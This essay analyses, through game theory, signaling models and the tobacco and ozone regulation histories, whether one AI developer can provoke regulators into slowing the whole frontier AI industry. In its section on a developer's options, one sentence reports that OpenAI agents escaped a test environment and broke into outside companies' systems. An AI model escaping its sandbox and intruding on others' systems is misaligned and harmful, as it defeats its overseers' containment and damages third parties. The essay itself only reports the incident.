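# Can one AI developer provoke regulators into imposing an industry-wide slowdown?

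## What would it take for one AI developer to slow the whole industry?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability. In 2026 the group includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines a frontier model more exactly, as one that comes close to or exceeds the average capabilities of the most capable existing models and differs from other models in scale, design or the resulting mix of abilities. That standard rises as the field advances, so a company that stops training eventually stops being a frontier developer, even though its models are as good as before.

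Some leaders of these companies think the field is moving too fast. A central worry in 2026 is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little or no human work. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development without stopping it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of four large developers all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period.

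This is good evidence that senior people want the option of slowing AI development, but weaker evidence of what their companies would give up for it. The July signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing it, but not to slow anything yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in the newsletter thezvi, counted them as only about 4 percent of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division.

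### Why a developer that wants a slower field still races

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling described the same predicament in ice hockey. A player in the paper admits that going without a helmet is foolish, but says that he does so because the others do and that everyone would wear one if the league required it. Many players believed that a helmet made them less effective, so the first to wear one would be at a disadvantage.

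*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies this reasoning to AI companies. It describes a collective action problem in which the companies would be better off if they all took care, but each expects to do better by taking less care. The table below replaces the letters in the paper's payoff table with invented numbers, of which only the order matters. Firm A's payoff comes first in each cell.

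| | Firm B slows | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both firms prefer the top left cell, where both slow, to the bottom right one, where both race. But A does better by racing whatever B does. If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Trusting B to slow doesn't change this. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is one point more at any value of *p*. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

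The 4 in the table stands for the rewards of leading. A company that gets ahead can secure scarce chips, data and researchers, and its customers find it costly to switch. Askell and colleagues conceded that these advantages may be weak, since a follower can learn from the leader's research and wait until the rules are clearer. Companies have less reason to race when these advantages are weaker.

The order of these payoffs is open to dispute. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which deals with states instead of companies, recounts an argument that the race is a trust dilemma, because racing makes war and loss of control more likely for everyone. In the table, that would mean lowering the reward for racing against a slower rival from 4 to, say, 2. Slowing is then the better choice whenever *p* exceeds one half, and reassurance between rivals could be enough to bring it about. The true payoffs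 could also favor racing more than the table does. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earned 2 each per round, while two safe players earned 1 each. Mutual safety was better for both only once the accumulated risk of losing everything passed about 13 percent. Companies that think the danger is smaller than some such figure have no shared interest in slowing.

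Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, worked out how the level of danger changes the game. In their model two profit-maximising firms choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between the two. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. The result depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous racing is:

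- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain pacing.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, each firm will pace if it expects the other to, and will race if it expects the other to race.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing remains stable and all-out racing does not.

With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the two hazard cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh set the hazard at 0.9, where both firms would gain from pacing together, and let the leader slow until its rival caught up while the rival raced throughout. The leader earned 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing from the start. That loss of about 1.5 percent is enough for a profit-maximising firm to refuse to slow alone. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains from a brief slowdown even if its rival never slows, because the disaster risk it avoids is worth more than the lead it gives up.

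In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark made the practical case against slowing alone. They wrote that one company could pause immediately, but that "it would change who the front-runner is" and would not start the wider deliberation they thought was missing. If the least cautious developers caught up, everyone could be less safe. They thought a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each must be able to check that the others have stopped. Checking is hard because a company can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo. Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so too.

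The argument is convenient for the company that made it. Scientific American observed that this call for readiness to slow down came from one of the fastest-moving developers. The argument also depends on how close the rivals are, since a developer with a year's lead could pause for some months and still be ahead. In September, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he said, their appeals were a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the regulated firms instead of the public. His challenge is a weak test of sincerity at moderate levels of danger, where a sincere company and a cynical one would both decline to slow alone. It is a stronger test for a company that describes the danger as extreme, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model even a selfish leader would slow down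 for a while at that level of danger.

### What counts as success

A government can change the payoffs by penalizing firms that race. Suppose the penalty is 2 points. A firm that races then gets 2 if its rival slows and −1 if its rival races, while a firm that slows gets 3 and 0 in the same cases. Both firms therefore slow, and each gets 3. If the penalty applies only to Firm A, Firm A slows and Firm B keeps racing. Firm B gets 4, while Firm A, which wanted the whole industry to slow, gets 0, less than the 1 it would get if both firms raced without a penalty.

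An industry-wide slowdown is a binding government rule that delays or limits the training or release of frontier models, both for the firm that asked for it and for its competitors. The rule must actually make training or release happen later than it otherwise would. A limit on release alone would qualify, although developers could still train stronger models and use them internally. Alaga and Schuett wanted a pause to also cover models already on the market and the publication of related research.

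Several government and company measures on AI safety, including new reporting duties, don't meet this definition. A law can require every developer to publish test results or admit inspectors without changing any release date. The first step of the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also belongs in this category. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its own employees, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Such access would not be a speed limit, though it would make a later one easier to verify.

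Voluntary pledges also fall short, however many companies sign them. In September 2026 a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged developers to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves, with independent verification, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Such a coordinated pause would last only as long as each developer kept to it. Alaga and Schuett set out four versions: public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, and a legal duty to pause. Only the last would meet the definition. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risk, called for a six-month halt to training. No company could be confident that the others would follow, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) notes that none paused, despite tens of thousands of signatures.

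Action against a single firm fails to slow the industry for the same reason the one-sided charge does. An order that makes one developer withdraw or delay a model leaves its competitors free to carry on.

### Five conditions, and who could meet them

For one developer's conduct to produce a slowdown in this strict sense, five things have to happen.

1. Officials notice. The developer's message or action has to reach people with authority, while they still have time to respond.
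2. They believe the danger. They have to accept that the risk is real and serious, although they hear of it from a company that might profit from the rule it wants.
3. They have legal power to act. Conviction is not enough if no statute lets them delay a model and they cannot pass one.
4. The rule covers all developers. It has to bind the rivals that would otherwise move ahead.
5. The rule delays them. Compliance has to cost the developers time, and not only paperwork.

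An attempt that fails on any one of these fails altogether. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* illustrated the time problem by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello, and the speed of AI to that of the hobbits trying to rouse him.

The fourth condition is a matter of degree. Schelling defined a number *k*, the smallest group whose members gain by restraining themselves even though others do not. A modest *k* is enough for some problems, but he pointed out that the outcome in whaling depends on how many vessels stay outside the agreement, since enough unrestrained whalers can make restraint worthless for everyone else. Frontier AI looks more like whaling, because a single unrestrained developer can take the lead. A US rule could bind every American company but leave out Chinese ones, and Amodei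 accepted that democracies can therefore slow down only as far as the lead of US companies over their Chinese competitors allows.

Five kinds of authority could impose a delay. Congress could pass a statute binding every developer that operates in the United States, which Felstead considered the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The US executive could act sooner, using powers that existing statutes give its agencies. US states could set conditions for companies that do business within their borders. The European Union could restrict the models that companies offer on its market. Other governments could do the same, most importantly China's, which has authority over the main developers outside American reach. In September 2026, White found in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world were struggling to reach a consensus.

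### The routes open to a single developer

A developer's mildest option is for its leaders to warn the public and officials that the technology is becoming dangerous, in the hope that voters and legislators will take up the matter. Warnings are easy to issue and mainly affect the first condition, attention.

A developer can also ask for a specific rule and agree to follow it. This gives officials a measure to adopt and removes the objection that the industry is united against regulation. OpenAI has put the responsibility on governments too. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, OpenAI argued in June that no single company should decide the pace of AI innovation.

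A developer can give officials evidence rather than opinion by disclosing what its model can do. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Such a disclosure can affect what officials believe as well as what they pay attention to, and the developer can make it without releasing the model.

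A developer could go further and release an alarming model or demonstration to the public, so that officials see the danger directly and feel pressure to act against everyone who could build the same thing. Members of the public would bear part of the risk without having agreed to it.

Finally, a developer can halt its own training or releases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had to pause training in the summer of 2026 after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside companies' systems. That pause was a response to a security failure, whereas a developer that halted to persuade governments to act would be giving up revenue and competitive position to show that it believes its own warnings.

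## Why would a government act on one company's signal?

A frontier developer knows things about its models that officials do not, such as the results of unpublished tests and how quickly its next system is improving. Officials could use that knowledge to decide whether to slow the industry. But a developer that would profit from a slowdown has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and officials know this but would struggle to check its warning. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists this information gap among the features that make regulatory capture more likely in AI, along with rapid innovation and the concentration of resources in a few firms.

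### What officials can learn from a free warning

The standard model of this problem comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender who knows some fact sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In the simplest version, the message is cheap talk, meaning that the sender gives up nothing by sending it, so a sincere and an insincere sender can both send it. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behavior alone, a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's will report only which of several ranges the fact lies in.

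Suppose the danger from AI could be anywhere from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Officials want restrictions as strict as the danger warrants, and the company always wants them 0.1 stricter. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between what it wants and what it gets. If officials believed the company's precise figures, a company that saw a danger of 0.4 would report 0.5. Officials would learn to subtract 0.1, and the company would then exaggerate further.

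A coarser report avoids this. The company can say "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and officials can respond with restrictions at the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A company that sees a danger of exactly 0.3 would like restrictions of 0.4, halfway between the two responses, so either message suits it equally well. It prefers to say "high" above that point and "low" below it, so it has no reason to lie. If the company wanted restrictions only 0.02 stricter than officials did, it could credibly use up to five grades of warning. If it wanted them 0.25 stricter or more, officials would learn nothing from its reports. By this reasoning, an AI developer might persuade officials that the danger is high, but not that it justifies a nine-month delay instead of a six-month one.

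Officials must choose whether or not to impose a slowdown. They put the chance of high danger at 0.2. A slowdown is worth 2 to them if the danger is high and −1 if it is low. At a probability *p* of high danger, its expected value is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, so they act only if *p* is at least 1/3. At 0.2 the expected value is −0.4, so they don't impose one.

In this example, a company knows the true level of danger and always warns officials when it is high. When the danger is low, it warns a fraction *x* of the time, because the slowdown would still be good for its business. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, officials who hear a warning should put the chance of high danger at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*x*).

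| How often companies that see low danger warn | Officials' belief after a warning | Expected value of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Half the time | 0.33 | 0 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Never | 1.00 | 2.00 |

In 100 cases like those in the second row, the danger is high in 20, and all 20 produce a warning. Of the 80 low-danger cases, 40 also produce a warning. So 20 of the 60 warnings are true, which is exactly the 1/3 that officials need.

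Warnings that a company loses nothing by giving belong in the top row. If officials acted on such warnings even occasionally, every company that would profit from a slowdown would warn every time. A warning would then leave the officials' belief at 0.2, which gives them no reason to act. Speeches and open letters alone would therefore not persuade officials who start out this skeptical.

That prediction depends on the company wanting a slowdown regardless of the danger. If it wanted one only when officials would too, even warnings it lost nothing by sending could reveal everything it knows, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. A developer that would lose money from a needless slowdown is therefore believable when it asks for one, and much of the argument about AI companies' motives is about whether any of them is in that position.

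### When paying a cost makes a warning credible

A company can also back its warning with a costly signal, such as delaying a profitable product, that a sincere company would send but an insincere one would find too expensive. Suppose a slowdown is worth 3 to a company that sees low danger, because it hampers competitors, and 8 to a company that sees high danger, because it also averts a disaster. If the signal would bring about the slowdown and costs between 3 and 8, only the company that sees high danger would gain by sending it.

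| Cost of the action | Who takes it | How officials respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sincere company always, the insincere one half the time | They act one time in three |
| 5 | Only the sincere company | They always act |
| 10 | Neither company | They do nothing |

If signaling costs 5, the insincere company stays quiet because it would gain only 3, so officials can treat a signal as proof of sincerity. If signaling costs 1, both companies would signal if officials always acted, so officials cannot always act. When officials act on one signal in three, the insincere company expects to gain 3 × 1/3 = 1, which equals the cost, so it is indifferent between signaling and staying quiet. If it signals half the time, officials who see a signal believe there is a 1/3 chance that the company is sincere, which leaves them indifferent between acting and not acting. The sincere company still expects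 to gain 8/3 from a signal that costs 1, so it always signals.

On average, officials gain nothing from a weak signal of this kind, because they impose a slowdown in a third of the dangerous cases and a sixth of the safe ones, and the gains and losses cancel out. At a cost of 5, they gain 0.4 on average.

Economists call an equilibrium separating if the two kinds of company behave differently, pooling if they behave alike, and semi-separating if one of them randomizes, as in the top row of the table. Potters and van Winden (1992) found only separating and pooling equilibria when lobbying had a moderate cost and the policymaker already leaned toward the lobby's preferred policy. Weinreb and Ricart-Huguet (2014), in *A correction to Potters and van Winden (1992)*, proved that a semi-separating equilibrium also exists under those conditions. A moderate cost therefore does not guarantee that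 lobbying will distinguish sincere lobbies from insincere ones.

Officials, however, don't know the 3 and the 8. If hampering competitors is actually worth 6 to the company, its willingness to give up 5 no longer proves anything. Officials also have to judge how much the company gave up. A company that halts training to fix a security flaw would have halted anyway, so it gives up almost nothing by calling the halt a warning.

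The timing of the cost matters too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models four kinds of costly signal in rivalry between states over powerful AI, and these also apply to companies. A developer that scraps a finished model pays a sunk cost, which it cannot recover. One that signs a contract with heavy penalties for resuming work ties its hands, and pays only if it breaks the contract. A continuing halt is a cost paid in instalments, so officials can see each month whether the company still thinks it worth paying. A testing laboratory is a reducible cost if the company could later recover some of the money by renting it out.

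Evidence can make a company's signal credible, as a sacrifice can. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two extremes in the study of communication. In verifiable disclosure, a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A company without a dangerous model cannot demonstrate one to outside experts, so a successful demonstration corresponds to the bottom row of the first table. But it proves only what the model can do. Officials still have to judge how much harm would follow, and nobody can demonstrate a system that does not exist yet.

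Even an unproven claim gains some credibility if officials can investigate it. *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (Rasmusen, 1993) studies politicians who would like to rely on a lobbyist's knowledge without the effort of checking it. In the example above, suppose that officials check half of all warnings and that an insincere company loses 4 if exposed. A false warning then brings an expected gain of 1.5 from going unchecked and an expected loss of 2 from being caught, so the company stays quiet. For AI, this deterrent depends on the government's ability to test frontier models.

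All these methods show that a company believes its warning, but not that the warning is right. If a sincere company's assessments are correct 60 percent of the time, whether the danger is high or low, its warning raises the officials' estimate of the probability of high danger from 0.2 to only 0.27. They will act only if its assessments are right at least two-thirds of the time, however much the company sacrifices. Experts disagree widely about the risks of AI, so I expect a developer with a good record of honesty would find it harder to convince officials that it is right than that it is sincere.

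### What a developer could gain from rules on its rivals

In the example, a company that sees little danger values a slowdown at 3, even though the rule would bind that company too. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) offers an explanation. A firm can profit immediately by raising its competitors' costs, because they produce less and the market price goes up, even if none of them goes out of business. By contrast, a firm that cuts its prices to ruin a competitor loses money at once and may never recover it. The paper notes that a mandatory product standard could exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

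The strategy is profitable if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the dominant firm's own average cost. For example, a rule might add 6 cents to small AI companies' cost of answering one more query and raise the market price by 2 cents. If the rule costs the dominant firm 1 cent per query, the firm earns an extra cent on every query it still sells. The price rises most when customers have no alternative, and the dominant firm gains nothing if they would all leave at the slightest increase.

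Many AI rules impose a fixed cost instead, such as a compliance department or a set of required tests. A $50 million cost is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 50 percent for one with $100 million. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that Salop and Scheffman's formal model dealt with variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost does not raise the cost of answering each query, so it helps the dominant firm mainly by driving small companies out or keeping new ones from starting.

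A developer with this motive should therefore favor rules that are expensive to comply with but that a very large company can easily afford. Such rules would do little to slow frontier development, because a rival with sales of $20 billion would pay 0.25 percent of its revenue and keep training. The theory explains support for licensing and paperwork better than support for a real slowdown, which would also hold back the company that asked for it.

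A company's support for a rule that treats all developers equally still does not prove that it is acting in good faith. Salop and Scheffman found that raising every firm's costs equally can increase the whole industry's profits, provided newcomers cannot easily enter, demand is not very sensitive to price, and marginal costs rise by more than average costs. In AI, foreign models outside the rule would weaken that effect because customers could switch to them.

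### Showing that a strict rule is affordable

Officials may accept that a danger is real but think the remedy is too expensive. In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, Denicolò (2008) worked out how a company could change their minds by adopting the remedy before anyone requires it.

His model has two firms and two periods. Each firm can use a dirty technology or a cleaner one that costs more. The firms know whether the extra cost is low or high, but the government does not. The first firm is better at using the clean technology, so a rule requiring it would hurt the second firm more. The government cares only about the good of society. It would require the clean technology if it knew the cost was low, but it thinks a low cost is too unlikely to justify acting without more evidence. The first firm profits from the rule whether the cost is low or high, so the government has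 no reason to believe its assurances about cost. Switching to the clean technology early is a better signal, because the firm gives up more by doing so when the cost is high.

In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, rescaled so that each firm earns 100 per period without the rule, the rule raises the first firm's profit to 156 and cuts its rival's to 25 if the clean technology costs the first firm nothing extra. If the technology is expensive, the rule still raises the first firm's profit to 127, but switching early cuts it to 56 until the rule arrives. The firm would give up 44 now to gain 27 later, which is worthwhile only if the period after the rule counts for at least 1.65 times as much as the period before it, for instance because it lasts longer. Below that ratio, only a firm with low costs switches early, so the government can rely on the signal. Above it, firms with high costs sometimes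 switch too, and the government sometimes imposes a rule that does more harm than good.

Below the ratio, the company profits from the rule and the government is also right to impose it. Showing that an AI developer would gain from regulation is therefore not enough to show that the regulation is a mistake.

Denicolò thought the oil company Arco fitted his model. Arco developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked California to base its new fuel standards on it. The state adopted strict rules in 1992 despite the industry association's opposition, and the industry became more concentrated afterward. He also cited DuPont, which held patents on substitutes for the chemicals it wanted governments to restrict.

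An AI developer could use the same method to show that a safeguard is practical. If the access that Anthropic promised to outside evaluators worked smoothly, competitors would find it harder to argue that such access is unworkable. The method suits a slowdown less well. A developer that halts training reveals how much the halt costs it, but officials also worry about harm to other people, such as patients who would wait longer for new drugs. The model also applies only if one firm is better at complying than another. No special technique makes it cheaper to obey a six-month ban on training, though a company with large sales from existing products could withstand one more easily. Denicolò described the conditions for his result as restrictive.

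### Allies and uniform rules

Real governments also weigh how much trouble a rule will cause them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described reviewing proposed US regulations in the 1970s. He had expected businesses to welcome his attempts to get rid of costly rules, but some feared he would succeed. He explained this by comparing it to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported those laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a public reason to pass them. Bootleggers supported them because they removed the legal competition, and had money to spend on getting them passed.

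Yandle also thought that regulators try to limit their own burdens, including the risk of mistakes, the work of enforcement and the anger of legislators. Simple rules that apply to everyone leave fewer chances for mistakes and are easier to enforce, even when they are wasteful. For example, regulators required petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, although a target for the whole plant would have reduced pollution as much for far less money.

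The theory suggests that an AI developer would do well to ally with safety campaigners behind a simple rule, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size. Such a rule would be crude, but it would bind competitors too. The cigarette maker Philip Morris similarly backed federal tobacco regulation alongside health groups. The choice of moral argument also matters. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later article by another economist with government experience, found that which arguments win can vary dramatically between administrations. Officials unmoved by talk of human extinction might respond to a warning about cyberattacks.

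The alliance works only if both parties want the same law. The Sunday closing laws served Baptists and bootleggers equally well, but a campaigner who wants training to stop gains little from a developer's proposal for more testing. Yandle's division of supporters into moral and commercial is too simple for AI, since the same executive can fear a disaster and want to beat the competition. He also expected regulation to change slowly, because existing rules came out of long political struggles.

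### Why timing matters

Large changes sometimes come quickly, and in 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces his idea to earlier work that described organizations as full of solutions that didn't yet have problems to solve. Kingdon described three separate streams in politics: problems that compete for attention, policies that experts have already worked out, and political conditions such as the public mood and the party in power. When the three come together, they open a policy window, a short period in which major change is possible.

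A focusing event can open a policy window. Kingdon used the term loosely for a crisis, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses the stricter definition that the political scientist Thomas Birkland proposed in 1997. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it causes harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland called such events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will attract.

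A developer's public disclosure that its model can break into banks could meet this definition before anyone suffers a loss, but a private briefing to officials could not, because the public would not hear of it. Gradual progress toward recursive self-improvement also fits poorly. DeLeo and colleagues made a similar point about the COVID-19 pandemic, which experts had foreseen and which unfolded over a long period. They added that bad news can have much the same effect as a sudden event if it accumulates fast enough.

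Attention does not reliably lead to new rules. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Congress broke a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings attract intense attention in the United States but seldom change policy, because rival groups fill the debate with competing accounts of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a single event usually doesn't create an opportunity for policy change, and that experience of a problem has to build up first. Some laws passed after disasters only give existing programs more money.

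A developer can control whether a proposal is ready. Attention often moves on before anyone has time to design a solution from scratch, and most policy windows close unused (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). According to a Commons Library summary of Kingdon's work, a window can also close because no single alternative emerges. A developer with a draft bill and allies in Congress could use an accident it did nothing to cause, while one without them could spend a great deal on a dramatic signal and get only a week of headlines.

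### Hostile officials and foreign rivals

The signaling models assume that officials want to get the answer right and will respond to good evidence. A government may instead see the company as a political enemy. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, when two sides' interests are completely opposed, cheap talk leaves them no better off than meaningless noise would. Few governments are that opposed to a company, since even officials who dislike it would rather avoid a catastrophe. But they can act on both the dislike and the concern by restricting only the company that gave the warning.

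Fear of a foreign rival changes what officials think a slowdown is worth. In the example with a prior belief of 0.2, a needless slowdown cost 1. If officials think it would also hand China the lead, they might put the cost at 4. They would then act only if they thought the probability of high danger was at least 2/3, and they would ignore warnings if companies that see low danger warned more than one time in eight. If officials think China would build the same dangerous system anyway, a slowdown might be worth nothing to them even when the danger is high, and then no signal about the danger could persuade them, however costly or sincere.

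Developers have helped make governments reluctant to slow AI development. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how AI companies have presented themselves as essential to national security and cited foreign competition when asking for lighter regulation. When a developer warns of disaster but also insists that its country must stay ahead, officials become more worried about the technology but less willing to slow it down.

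## What happened in other industries that asked to be regulated?

Companies in older industries have also asked governments for rules that would bind their competitors. In the two best-documented cases, tobacco and ozone-depleting chemicals, the largest American producer came to support controls it had fought for years. Each company eventually got a rule, but the terms differed considerably from what it had wanted.

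### Philip Morris and the tobacco law of 2009

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, claimed authority over tobacco, arguing that nicotine is a drug and cigarettes are devices for delivering it. Philip Morris, the country's largest cigarette maker, and four competitors challenged this in court. In March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency this power, but by then Philip Morris had already decided to seek FDA regulation. Barker's *Thank You for Regulating*, a law review article from early 2009, dates that decision to February 2000, a month before the ruling.

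*Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) concludes from internal documents that the company sought regulation mainly to repair its reputation. The documents became public through a 1998 settlement between tobacco companies and 46 states. Almost half of Americans viewed Philip Morris unfavorably in the late 1990s, which hurt its share price, political influence and staff morale. In a company poll from March 2001, the unfavorable share fell from 50 to 35 percent once people knew that Philip Morris supported FDA regulation. Executives also thought that some regulation was inevitable and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder law than a later Democratic one.

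Before publicly explaining its support for regulation, Philip Morris ran 12 focus groups to find out which explanations people would believe. Participants found commercial motives more plausible than moral ones, so the company talked mostly about stability and predictability. The theory of cheap talk predicts this reaction to a cigarette maker that claims to care about health. An AI developer that says what it would gain from a rule might likewise be easier to believe than one that mentions only the public good.

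Philip Morris also drafted much of the legislation it was asking for. Its law firm had written several model bills before the company published its position in March 2001, and its lobbyists gave suggested wording to members of Congress. The table compares some of what the company wanted with the law that passed eight years later, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) and in Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks's *Compromise or Capitulation?* (2009).

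| What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | What the 2009 law did |
|---|---|
| Text-only warnings on 25 percent of the pack | Required graphic warnings on half of the front and back |
| Freedom to call cigarettes "light" | Prohibited the word |
| No changes that would spoil the taste for adult smokers | Let the FDA order such changes |
| Approval of lower-risk cigarettes based on the benefit to individual smokers | Made the FDA consider the health of the whole population |
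| No power to remove nicotine entirely | Let the FDA reduce nicotine, but not to zero |

The company got only the last of these five wishes, but it did better on two other points. Congress banned candy and fruit flavors but exempted menthol, and the Congressional Research Service reported that many people believed this exemption was given in exchange for Philip Morris's support. Congress also let products already on the market in February 2007 stay there without the review that new ones would need.

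Getting the law took nine years. Two bills that Philip Morris favored in 2001 failed. In 2004 it joined the main health charities in supporting a stricter bill, which passed the Senate but not the House. McDaniel and Malone thought the company probably knew this bill would fail, and that being associated with the charities may have mattered as much to it as getting the law. But Philip Morris kept supporting similar bills until one passed, which suggests it did want a law. The House passed a version in 2008 that the Senate never took up. In June 2009, with Democrats in control of Congress and the White House, the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009) passed the Senate by 79 votes to 17 and the House by 307 to 97, and became law.

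The law applied to every cigarette maker, but Philip Morris's main competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it. Together they had about 38 percent of the market, while Philip Morris had about half. Smokers tend to buy the brand they already know if companies can barely advertise, so the competitors feared that marketing restrictions would keep market shares where they were. Both joined a lawsuit against the new law within months. The FDA's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2009) does not list Philip Morris among the plaintiffs. The competitors' opposition was useful to Philip Morris. Years earlier, one of its lawyers had told a member of Congress that hostility from other cigarette makers would keep the proposal from looking like a favor to the tobacco industry.

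Health campaigners disagreed about whether they had won. AOL News' *Congress Passes Historic Tobacco Bill* reported that about a thousand health and consumer groups endorsed the bill. Glantz and colleagues thought that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market and Philip Morris led it. They also warned that the company could use its status as an FDA-regulated business to rebuild its image. The trade publication CStore Decisions also reported, in *Big Tobacco May Benefit from FDA Ruling* (2009), that the rules could keep new companies out. Philip Morris has kept its lead, and its Marlboro brand alone had 39.5 percent of the US retail cigarette market in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Altria Q3 2026* (2026). But Marlboro was dominant long before 2009, and nobody knows what its share would have been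 without the law.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

In the mid-1970s the chemical company DuPont had more than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of world capacity for making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The next year, DuPont promised in a newspaper advertisement to stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard. *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace, cites a trade magazine report from two weeks later in which the company's chairman called the theory "a load of rubbish".

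DuPont then learned how costly a national rule could be. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans, while European governments rejected that approach. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports an estimate that American producers lost 20 percent of the global market because of the ban. The ban also left them with too many factories, and inflation-adjusted prices did not rise for more than a decade. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed further limits in 1980, DuPont helped organize an industry alliance to resist them.

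In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont's scientists began a review in June 1986 and found that growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. That September the company announced that it supported international limits. Its American allies did the same, but European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in developing substitutes and wanted a treaty to exploit it. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in production by the end of the century.

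Many people have concluded that DuPont acted to make money from the substitutes, and there is good evidence that it expected to. CFCs had become a low-margin business. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and few companies had the engineering skill and capital to make them. At five times the price, DuPont could lose four-fifths of its sales volume and still take in as much revenue, although its costs would be higher too. Most customers could afford the increase, because CFCs made up a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, but they would not switch voluntarily, so only governments could create this market. A DuPont manager later told MIT Sloan Management Review, in *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". Limits raise the price of the old chemical while it is still sold and then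 create demand for the new one.

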